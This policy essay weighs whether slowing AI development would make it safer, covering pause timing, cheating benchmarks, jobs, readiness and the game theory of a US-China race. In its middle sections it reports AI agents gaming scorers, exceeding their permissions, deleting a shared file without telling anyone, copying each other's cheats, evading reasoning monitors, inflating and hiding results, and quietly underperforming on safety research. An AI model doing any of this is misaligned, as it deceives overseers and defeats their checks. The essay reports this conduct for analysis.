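This proposal is close to what some opponents want. Zuckerberg says that devoting most computing power to serving people, instead of racing toward recursive self-improvement, is one of the best ways to develop AI safely. He would let each company decide whether to do this, while Fist and colleagues would have the government push companies toward it. If research never speeds up dangerously, no company crosses a threshold and the rule does little harm.

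A more immediate problem for an agreement among companies is antitrust law, which might prohibit even a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe, according to Lawfare, a legal publication. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported in September on a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at their paying subscribers' expense. A government could solve that problem by making the rule itself, but then it would hold the power that Andreessen distrusts. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* concedes that many international versions of such a rule would tend to concentrate power and centralize development.

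If each of the three claims independently has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 34%. That is a good argument against an immediate, expensive slowdown, but a weaker one against the letter, which asks only for the means to slow down later. At 34%, building those means is worthwhile on average if having them when needed is worth at least about three times what they cost.

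People who believe in the dial of progress would answer that the main harm comes later, when a government uses those means badly. Fist and colleagues share this concern, and say that no policy should create a regulator that is likely to be misused. But they also want the government to help develop data centers where inspectors could verify what the chips are doing, and a government could use that technology to enforce foolish limits as well as wise ones.

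## Would extra time make AI safer?

Most arguments for slowing AI down assume that AGI would become safer while people waited. The first factual disagreement among the six positions is about how much safer it would become each year. In the timing models, the wait can differ by more than a century depending on whether safety work removes 10% or 1% of the risk each year. It also matters whether the risk falls fastest early, while models are still fairly weak, or late, when researchers can study something close to the dangerous system.

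### "What would you do with the extra time?"

Amodei recalls that people always asked this question when a pause came up in 2023. He thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. He compares work on their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do all these things, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so he now expects a lot from an extra year or two.

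Amodei's estimate depends on his belief that the danger varies with how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. In his November essay, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz calls this view the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it instead of arguing for it. But he concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

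Irving doubts that this will last. In his interview with Reed, he said the leading labs plan to train models to have good character, get them to help supervise one another as they grow stronger, and watch them closely for bad behavior. He thinks this combination could work, but he expects a "phase shift" when models move from human level to superintelligence, and all the labs' evidence comes from before that point.

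He gave an example from Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. The team had trained it mainly to answer factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. When they also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions without racism but readily wrote horribly racist poems, so its good behavior hadn't carried over to the new kind of task. Amodei was already more optimistic about this when the two worked together at OpenAI, where they sketched out their disagreement on blackboards in 2018 or 2019.

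A year of studying current models could remove a lot of the risk if good behavior carries over as well as Amodei hopes. If Irving is right, it might remove very little, and researchers would have to spend the year differently. His nonprofit, Resolution, uses mathematics and scaled-down experiments to imitate the problems that arise when an AI is smarter than its supervisors. Even proof that a popular method must fail would help, because companies could stop relying on it. Researchers could have worked on some of that theory without the models of 2026, so the question people asked in 2023 had a better answer than Amodei acknowledges.

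### Pause late or pause early?

The bacteria comparison is also an argument for pausing late. If research on today's models is so much more useful than research on those of 2023, research on the models of 2028 may be more useful still. Bostrom similarly assumes that safety work would go fastest just after AGI exists. A short pause at the end would also let companies take safety measures that would ruin them in a race. Irving suggests that they could move people and computing power from capabilities to safety, and use safer algorithms that run 2 to 10 times slower.

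But nobody knows when the end is. The driver in Häggström's fog can't plan to brake just before the edge of the canyon, because he can't see it. The useful period may also be short. Suppose models become worth studying in this way two doublings of METR's time horizon before they become dangerous. Researchers would then have about seven months at the rate Kinniment and colleagues measured in November, or 14 at the older rate. They would have less than seven months if AI took over more of the research that produces new models.

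Stopping may also get harder as superintelligence gets closer. A company that thinks it is months away has more to lose by waiting than one that thinks it is ten years away, and more to fear from a rival that doesn't wait. Lifland expects alignment to take many years, so he thinks a pause of a few months just before superintelligence would be far too short anyway.

Suppose launch risk is 50%, a one-year pause now would remove a tenth of it, and a one-year pause later would remove four tenths. The early pause leaves a risk of 45% and the late one leaves 30%. But if the late pause has only a 20% chance of happening, planning on it leaves an average risk of 46%, slightly worse than an early pause that is certain to happen. With these numbers, planning to pause late is better only if the late pause is more than a quarter as likely to happen as the early one.

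These figures are invented, and real estimates of either quantity would be little better than guesses. But they show how two people can agree that late research is far more productive and still disagree about when to stop. A compromise is also possible, because an early slowdown that produced working inspections and agreements would make a late pause more likely.

### How fast is misbehavior falling?

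The best available evidence on how quickly AI safety is improving comes from tests of reward hacking, in which an AI passes the checks on a task while violating its purpose, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. Some developers have improved very quickly by this narrow measure.

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. GPT-6 Astra did so in none. The improvement is impressive, but OpenAI already knew what kind of failure to look for. A score of zero also doesn't rule out the behavior, because the true rate could be about 3% even after 100 clean trials.

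Outside tests also show large differences between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives agents ordinary tasks and records how often they cheat. It covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios, which Gray Swan keeps private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file another team was still using, without reporting it.

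| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

From Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the rate fell by about 70%, but the margins of error are wide, and the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The differences between developers are larger than most of the improvements within one developer's models. The worst-performing companies could therefore improve a lot just by adopting the best current practice, which might take them months and wouldn't require a scientific breakthrough. If one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, giving these companies time to catch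 up could be one of the most valuable uses of a delay.

The cheating rate is not a general measure of safety. Faisal reports that models rank differently when Gray Swan tests whether attackers can hijack an agent with hidden instructions, with some of Google's models among the strongest. Cheating does seem somewhat connected to worse behavior, since Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat in training later became misaligned in more serious ways. But no experiment has shown how a fall in cheating would affect the chance that a superintelligence takes over.

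### Why low scores may not be enough

A model that behaves well alone may misbehave in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on six frontier models, with 20,111 agents. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Once they saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated.

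Even when an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it went on to cheat. Agents who had seen a successful cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new task with no record of other agents' work (70%, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no cheat). In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

These results make Gray Swan's lowest scores less reassuring. About 1,200 agents took part in the July attack, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages. If each of 1,200 agents had a 0.8% chance of cheating on its own, about ten would cheat, and others could then copy them. Vaid's agents could see one another's work by design, so companies might prevent much of this copying by keeping agents apart, although OpenAI's agents were supposed to be apart too.

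Researchers also miss some of the cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to search its test records for actions that broke the rules. It checked the monitor's results against cheating that people had found by hand, but still treats its figures as minimum estimates. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that its counts reflect what its detection tool found, not an absolute rate. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that software can reliably detect when a model takes one, but this method counts only the planted shortcuts.

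AI models can also become more dangerous while cheating less often. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that more capable models could cause more harm even if they cheated no more often. If a new model cheats 70% less than the old one, but each successful cheat does ten times as much damage, the expected damage triples. Any estimate of safety progress therefore has to account for how much more powerful the models have become.

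### Can researchers see what a model is thinking?

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help with this because it doesn't rely only on how the model behaves in a test. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, partly by examining the model's internal workings and its training data. The fourth team, which had access to neither, failed.

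That is encouraging for supporters of delay, since it suggests that researchers can learn to detect goals that a model doesn't reveal. But Anthropic had planted the goal, so it could tell the teams when they were right, and the teams knew there was something to find. People inspecting a superintelligence would have no list of its goals to check their findings against, so they could find three bad goals and never learn about a fourth.

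An easier method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. There are signs that this method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, at least when researchers told them to try. OpenAI thinks the problem may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, and it found no evidence that the models hide reasoning inside innocent text. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions, so the model's behavior improved even as one of the main ways of checking it became weaker.

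None of this shows how much launch risk falls each year. The tests suggest that developers can sometimes reduce a known kind of bad behavior by half or more in one generation, which supports Amodei's belief that time is useful. There is much less evidence that researchers are getting better at finding problems they don't already know about, as they would need to if superintelligence brought new ones.

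### Can AI do the safety work?

A year of waiting could improve safety far more if AI did most of the safety research. The leading companies hope to use AI for this, though Lifland calls their plans "nebulous". AI that could do this would also speed up capabilities research, so the benefit of waiting depends on which kind of research it speeds up more.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether AI can carry out a whole research project. The researchers chose a training method that people had recently invented, in which an AI teaches itself from its own mistakes. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one, and gave them 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. Neither model had seen the paper on the human-invented method or had access to the internet.

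Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human invention. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous measure, but it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% once the researchers accounted for that. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up.

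The models also exaggerated their success. Both repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would raise their scores, although they had identified this as misleading in their reasoning. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out. The researchers had to check everything by hand, which removes much of the benefit of using AI. But this was only one task, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast.

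Exaggeration by an AI is especially dangerous in safety research, because developers may not discover that an improvement was overstated until the system does something they can't undo. If the AI overstates an improvement in capabilities, the next model disappoints them and they try again. In November 2026 OpenAI also reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

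AI does much better when a computer can score the result. The models that far outperformed two human researchers on a safety problem in the Anthropic experiment could measure their progress. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents couldn't. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of ordinary office work at Epoch AI, in which none of six models met the standard the group expects of an employee.

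Capabilities research is easier for AI to speed up than safety research, because much of it comes down to raising a score. Suppose that building a dangerous system and learning to make it safe would each take four years without AI's help. If AI makes the capabilities work five times faster and the safety work only 1.5 times faster, the dangerous system arrives after about ten months and the safety methods after two years and eight months. Even though AI sped up both, the safety methods would arrive nearly two years after the dangerous system unless AI development were slowed.

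Irving hopes that theory will be an exception. AI can suggest conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and check proofs, so mathematicians might automate much of the work without trusting the AI's account of its own results. People would still have to judge whether a theorem described the real system. If they could do so, a pause that shifted computing power from building new models to AI work on theory might make safety progress much faster than ever.

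### What would settle the question?

*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are "shared safety bars". To set such a bar, the companies would need to agree on what to measure, and a falling rate of known kinds of cheating wouldn't be enough.

Each company could track what share of serious problems it discovered only after it began using a model, rather than in earlier tests. OpenAI's discovery of its agents' message board after the July attack would count as a late discovery. If the share of late discoveries fell steadily while models became more capable, people would have good reason to think that safety research was keeping up.

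Researchers could also repeat Anthropic's hidden-goal experiment with every new generation of models. Some models should have no planted goal, and the teams looking for hidden goals shouldn't know which ones. To test Irving's phase shift, researchers could have weak models supervise stronger ones and gradually widen the gap between them. If supervision got steadily worse, they could estimate how wide the gap could get before it stopped working. If supervision suddenly collapsed, success with today's models would be little evidence that it would work on superintelligence, and there would be a strong case for stopping before the gap reached that point.

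Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* is a starting point for measuring AI's own contribution. It divides a frontier company's work into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. A similar list for safety research would show whether AI was speeding it up as much as capabilities work. Epoch AI could also repeat its invention test with an unpublished safety paper.

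Anthropic's six-week delay, meant partly to improve its next model's alignment, is a chance to measure how much waiting helps. The company could train two small models, one with its alignment methods from November and one with those from January, and let its embedded evaluators examine both without knowing which was which. If the evaluators couldn't tell the difference, six weeks was too short or the researchers were working on the wrong things.

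## Is society ready, and would it use the time?

Extra time could be valuable even if it did nothing for alignment, because society could use it to prepare. An AI that did exactly what its owner wanted could still put people out of work, help criminals attack hospitals or let a president rule without the army's consent. Many people argue that society isn't ready for transformative AI and that development should slow down until it is. Their argument depends on how unprepared society is and whether people would use extra time to prepare.

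### What would count as ready?

Hardly anyone thinks society is fully ready, so the word is only useful with a definition that someone could check. A society might count as ready if it could pass these tests:

- A law covers the most capable models, and a regulator has the staff and the power to block one.
- People who lose their income to AI, or never get a first job because of it, can rely on a plan that already has funding.
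- Defenders fix weaknesses at least as fast as AI finds them.
- No company, general or head of government could use obedient AI to seize power, because other people control enough of the systems to stop them.
- Courts have rules for AI systems that might be conscious, including what to do while nobody knows whether they are.

Most of these depend on speed. A regulator that takes two years to write a rule can cope with a technology that changes every ten years, but not with one that changes every six months. Slowing AI down would help that regulator, but it wouldn't help a country that had no regulator and wasn't trying to create one.

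### A century of change in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 arriving by 1935.

If everything after 1925 had happened ten times as fast, the first moon landing, which came about 44 years after 1925, would have come in mid-1929. The United States would have launched its atomic bomb project in October 1926 and bombed Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different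 course, "filled with far more risks".

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare experiencing a century of change in a decade to living through the whole century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day, because people would still think and act at their usual speed. Institutions have fixed schedules too. The US drug regulator must announce meetings of its advisers at least 15 days ahead, and in 2020 its advisers met about Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. At ten times the speed, that month would contain ten months' worth of change, and a president's four-year term would contain 40 years' worth.

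The forecast depends on how fast AI's contribution to research could grow. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI's research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year if the trends of early 2025 continued, because each year running a model of a given ability became about ten times more efficient and the computing power available for running models grew 2.5-fold. Once AI did as much research as people, total research effort would grow at close to AI's rate.

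They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold increase in research effort, allowing for easy discoveries running out and researchers duplicating one another's work. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow physical experiments as well. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, which is about 1,000 times what they think is necessary.

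That margin is less reassuring than it looks, because more thinking can't make a five-year drug trial finish in six months. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine lagged. But a century of progress in mathematics and software would change daily life much less than the century that brought antibiotics, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons. The forecast is more convincing for areas where AI can act through computers alone, such as cyberattacks, persuasion and AI research, and rapid progress in those areas would still give governments a lot to deal with.

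### What can wait for better AI?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some problems other than alignment can be left for an aligned superintelligence to solve, but not all of them. Some people who expect superintelligence disagree and think alignment is the only thing worth preparing for, because nothing else will matter if superintelligence is misaligned, and it can solve the remaining problems if it is aligned.

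| Problem | Can it wait for superintelligence? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Mostly | Better AI would soon overtake the work |
| Rules for nanotechnology | Mostly | The technology will probably come late |
| Preventing a seizure of power | No | Someone could seize power with weaker AI, and would then control the stronger AI |
| Defending against new weapons | No | The weapons could come before AI that can defend against them |
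| Rules for autonomous weapons and space | No | Countries are setting the precedents now |
| A promise between rivals to share the benefits | No | The winner would no longer have a reason to make it |

Suppose two countries have equal chances of building superintelligence first. Each values controlling everything at 1, controlling 80% at 0.95, controlling 20% at 0.7 and controlling nothing at 0. The value of 20% is high because even a fifth of an enormously rich world would give a country's people most of what they want. Without a deal, each country can expect 0.5. If they agree that the winner will keep 80% and give the loser 20%, each can expect about 0.83. But the winner would get 1 by refusing to share and only 0.95 by sharing, so they would have to make a binding deal before either knew who would win.

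Other preparations have to start early because they take years. Politicians serve terms of several years, and a treaty can take as long to negotiate. Officials also need time to learn enough to judge what an AI adviser tells them. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse complained that American and British civil servants doing sensitive work couldn't easily use the best models the public could buy. Fixing this would be cheap and wouldn't require slowing AI development.

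### Jobs at the end of 2026

AI may be affecting employment by leading employers to hire fewer people. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo cofounded. The researchers found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5%. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

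AI may not explain all of this. The researchers point out that interest rates rose and companies had hired far too many people during the pandemic. Their evidence on entry-level jobs is more specific but shows a smaller effect. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while across the whole economy it hardly changed. For example, an industry whose entry-level share averaged 20% would have seen it fall to between 18.4% and 19.4%.

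A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), finds larger effects among new graduates. For those with the majors most exposed to AI, employment soon after graduation fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Higher interest rates alone wouldn't obviously hurt these majors most, but the technology companies that overhired during the pandemic probably employ many of the same graduates.

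Changes at Anthropic may show where other employers are heading. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. By August, its interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and people could no longer keep up with what the agents produced. Even in non-technical jobs, reading everything their agents wrote would have taken employees half the working week. A regulator that had to check the work of many such companies would face the same problem with far fewer people.

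None of this amounts to mass unemployment, but it shows a gap in the safety net. American unemployment insurance generally pays people who have lost a job, so it does little for a graduate who never got one. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants the government to aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. This is a reasonable outline, but a student who graduates next spring can't rely on it. Some workers may adapt without much help, since the Burning Glass Institute describes AI as "opening new routes between jobs for those who can reach them".

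### Security, government and the harder questions

Software security is an unusually direct test of readiness because we can count the repairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, a security company critical of Glasswing, reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that the software's maintainers had been told about. About 4% had therefore been fixed, though maintainers may have had little time to deal with the most recent reports.

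A slowdown could help software maintainers catch up, but only if they kept working. Suppose AI reports 120 flaws a week and maintainers fix 100, so the backlog grows by 20 a week. If a new model doubled the number of reports, the backlog would grow by 140 a week. Without the new model, maintainers would need to work only 20% faster to stop the backlog from growing. But the new model might also be better at writing fixes, in which case a slowdown would delay that help as well as the extra reports.

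Governments have mostly made promises. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

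Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework within a year to manage AI's risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A year is very fast for international diplomacy, but METR's time horizons would grow about tenfold in that time if they kept doubling as fast as they did in November.

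Society's ability to prevent a seizure of power is harder to measure. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey. AI could remove that check by doing their jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centers spread across democratic countries and want developers to decide in advance what a model should do if a president's order may conflict with the constitution. Anthropic's embedded evaluators might discover a model with a secret loyalty, since auditors have found models' hidden goals in experiments. But the evaluators could do little about a government that openly demanded an army of obedient machines.

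Society is probably least prepared for digital minds. Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious, and companies have reasons to mislead people about it. A company selling AI companions would want them to seem to have feelings, while one selling AI workers would want them to deny having any. Rights designed for people, such as voting, may not work for AIs, because an AI that copied itself a million times could get a million votes.

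MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people will agree on which systems are conscious, so waiting for agreement could mean waiting indefinitely. A more practical test of readiness is whether the law has rules that make sense under uncertainty. They suggest, for example, requiring that any digital mind capable of feeling be able to express a wish to leave its situation, and banning simulations of living people without their consent. In 2025 they thought almost nobody had worked out what legal protections for digital minds might look like.

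### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 US adults conducted on September 24–28 by AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the United States, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the speed was about right. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say too fast, by 76% to 54%.

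A CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs. These views put the public closer to supporters of pacing than to those who want a ban or those who want AGI as soon as possible.

The AP-NORC poll also asked what the government should prioritize. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, the main reason President Trump gives for not slowing down. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters he could picture self-driving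 trucks running on the interstate day and night.

These answers don't show how much people would give up for a slower pace. Someone who says AI is moving too fast might change their mind if a slowdown shrank their pension or delayed a treatment they needed. People also have little confidence in those who would manage a slowdown. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

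The public also expects less from AI than the people who build it do. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and Anthropic's staff and found that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

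*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, reports that 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff answered in August. The researchers put each person's answers into an economic model. The median adult's answers implied US growth of 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. An economy that kept growing at the lower rate would double in about 13 years, compared with less than four and a half years at the higher rate.

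Anthropic's staff may be too optimistic about their own product, but they also use it more than almost anyone. If they are right, most people are preparing for a much smaller change than the one that is coming. Among both staff and ordinary workers, those who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. So if ordinary workers came to share the staff's view of what AI will be able to do, they would probably worry more about jobs, which might make the public more cautious.

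### Does "not ready" mean "slow down"?

In October 2023, Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published *We're not ready* (Karnofsky, 2023). He put the chance that misaligned AI would run the world at between 10% and 90% if people built it soon without changing course. He thought good enough information security could take years to build, that nobody could say when alignment research would succeed, and that even decades of hard work might not be enough. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

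Karnofsky would have paused AI development worldwide immediately if the decision had been his, including work on chips and better algorithms as well as large models. He would have lifted the pause when researchers knew how to go a little further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and reimposed it before the risk grew. But he didn't campaign for this, because he feared that governments would adopt a weaker version. He thought a moratorium that Congress passed with broad public support would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, because it would show other countries how seriously America took the danger. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to overturn it.

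Society would have been equally unready in both cases, but he expected the pause to lead to different results. A commenter on another 2023 essay, *AI pause will likely backfire*, argued more generally that a pause would be useful only if people used it to set up rules that would still reduce the risk after it ended. Otherwise, the overhang from the pause could leave society with less time to react to the most dangerous models than if nobody had paused.

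Delay can also reduce the urge to prepare. Suppose powerful AI is four years away and society completes two units of preparation a year, or eight in total. If a slowdown doubles the time to eight years and people keep working at the same rate, they complete 16. If they relax and complete only one unit a year, they still complete eight, and everyone waits four more years for AI's benefits. In this example, the slowdown improves preparation only if effort falls by less than half.

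### What people did with the years since 2023

The 2023 pause letter called for a six-month stop and for governments and companies to build institutions that could manage AI. The stop never happened, but more than three and a half years have passed, so we can check how much progress has been made on the institutions.

| What the letter asked for | What existed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shared safety rules for all labs, with outside audits | Companies still had their own rules, though Anthropic had let in embedded evaluators |
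| Capable new regulators | Britain had an institute that tested models, but the United States had no AI safety law |
| Liability when AI causes harm | Strict European product liability rules were about to start |
| Institutions to cope with economic disruption | Americans were still debating what kind of help to offer |

This poor record suggests that a six-month pause in 2023 would not have left society ready. But it is weaker evidence about what people would do during a pause, because developers spent those years racing and many politicians saw no emergency, whereas a binding pause would have signaled one.

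There is also evidence that societies adapt mainly under pressure. Within about three months of the July attack by OpenAI's agents, OpenAI had built a test for such behavior, AI companies' employees had published their letter, the Sanders-Casar bill was before Congress, and Anthropic had let its evaluators in. Some of this had begun before the attack, but a real incident seems to have prompted more action than years of warnings had.

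Learning from incidents works only if people can recover from them. A company can repair software after a break-in, and a government can change its unemployment insurance after a bad year for graduates. But people could not recover from a permanent dictatorship, and mistreatment of digital minds might not cause an incident that anyone would notice. Gradual exposure therefore prepares society well for ordinary cybercrime and job losses, but poorly for a seizure of power.

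More time would help workers even if nobody makes a plan. Suppose 3% of the people in an occupation retire or leave each year. By not replacing them, employers could eliminate about 26% of its jobs over ten years without laying anyone off, but only about 6% over two years. A slow decline does shift the harm to young people who would have filled those jobs, a pattern Burning Glass and RAISE US believe they are already seeing. A slowdown would therefore mostly protect older workers, and new graduates would still need help.

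MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways to make the period of fastest change more manageable. One is to require safety tests before release, which would probably need international agreement. Another, more surprising, is to start the acceleration earlier so that it lasts longer. If a century's worth of change had to happen by the end of 2034, starting in 2030 would mean 20 years' worth of change each year, while starting in 2027 would mean 12.5. People would have a slower pace and more years of good AI advice, but three fewer years to prepare before the acceleration began. That might be reasonable for employers and schools, but it would be dangerous if the safeguards against a seizure of power weren't in place by 2027.

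They also want people to agree in advance on what would count as the start, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise each step may seem too small to justify acting. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, but coding is only part of research, so people could argue for years about whether AI has passed that point. A government that wanted to use a slowdown well could set similar milestones for its preparations, such as a funded plan for young workers or a smaller backlog of security flaws, and publish its progress every few months.

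Guterres's deadline will provide some evidence of whether governments would do this. A framework with real oversight by November 2027 would be a good reason to trust them with more time. If they have only signed another declaration, supporters of a slowdown will need to explain why the next year would be different.

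## Could a slowdown hold, and what might it make worse?

The thought experiment of a button that slows every developer equally assumes full compliance. A real agreement would have to work between governments that suspect each other of cheating, and a badly designed one could be more dangerous than having none.

### Why both sides keep racing

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or slow down. As in the earlier treaty example, each government values winning at 1, the other's victory at 0.2 and a catastrophe at 0. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both slow down and 30% if either races, since one careless developer is enough to cause it. If there is no catastrophe, countries that move at the same speed have equal chances of winning, and a country that races alone always wins.

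If both sides slow down, each gets a value of 0.54, which is 90% of the 0.6 each would get from an even contest without a catastrophe. The table shows all four outcomes, with the American value first.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US slows down** | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.14, 0.70 |
| **The US races** | 0.70, 0.14 | 0.42, 0.42 |

If China slows down, the US gets a payoff of 0.70 by racing and 0.54 by slowing down. If China races, the US gets 0.42 by racing and 0.14 by slowing down. Racing is better for the US whatever China does, and the same is true for China. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 0.42, although each would get 0.54 if both slowed down.

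If both governments put the risk of catastrophe from racing above 46%, racing alone is worth less to each than the 0.54 it gets when both slow down. A government that expects the other to slow down will then do the same, but one that expects the other to race will still race. At a risk of 60%, a government does better by slowing down only if the other is more than 53% likely to slow down too. At a risk of 90%, a likelihood of just over 8% is enough.

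These figures assume that one country slowing down doesn't make the other's race any safer. If it did, a government that feared the risk was high might slow down alone. If the risk were 90%, for example, the US would do better to slow down even while China raced, as long as this cut the risk to below 70%.

Inspections can also change the answer, even when the fear is weaker. Suppose a government has some chance of catching a rival cheating early enough to rejoin the race on equal terms. If it does, the rival gets only what it would have got if both had raced. Keeping the agreement is still worth 0.54.

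| Risk of catastrophe if anyone races | Value of cheating undetected | Value of cheating if the other side finds out | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.48 | 81% |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.42 | 57% |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 25% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | None |

The more both governments fear a race, the weaker the inspections can be. How good the inspections must be depends on what the leaders of the less worried government believe. A promise to share the benefits would also help. At a risk of 30%, neither side would gain by cheating if it valued the other's victory at more than about 0.56.

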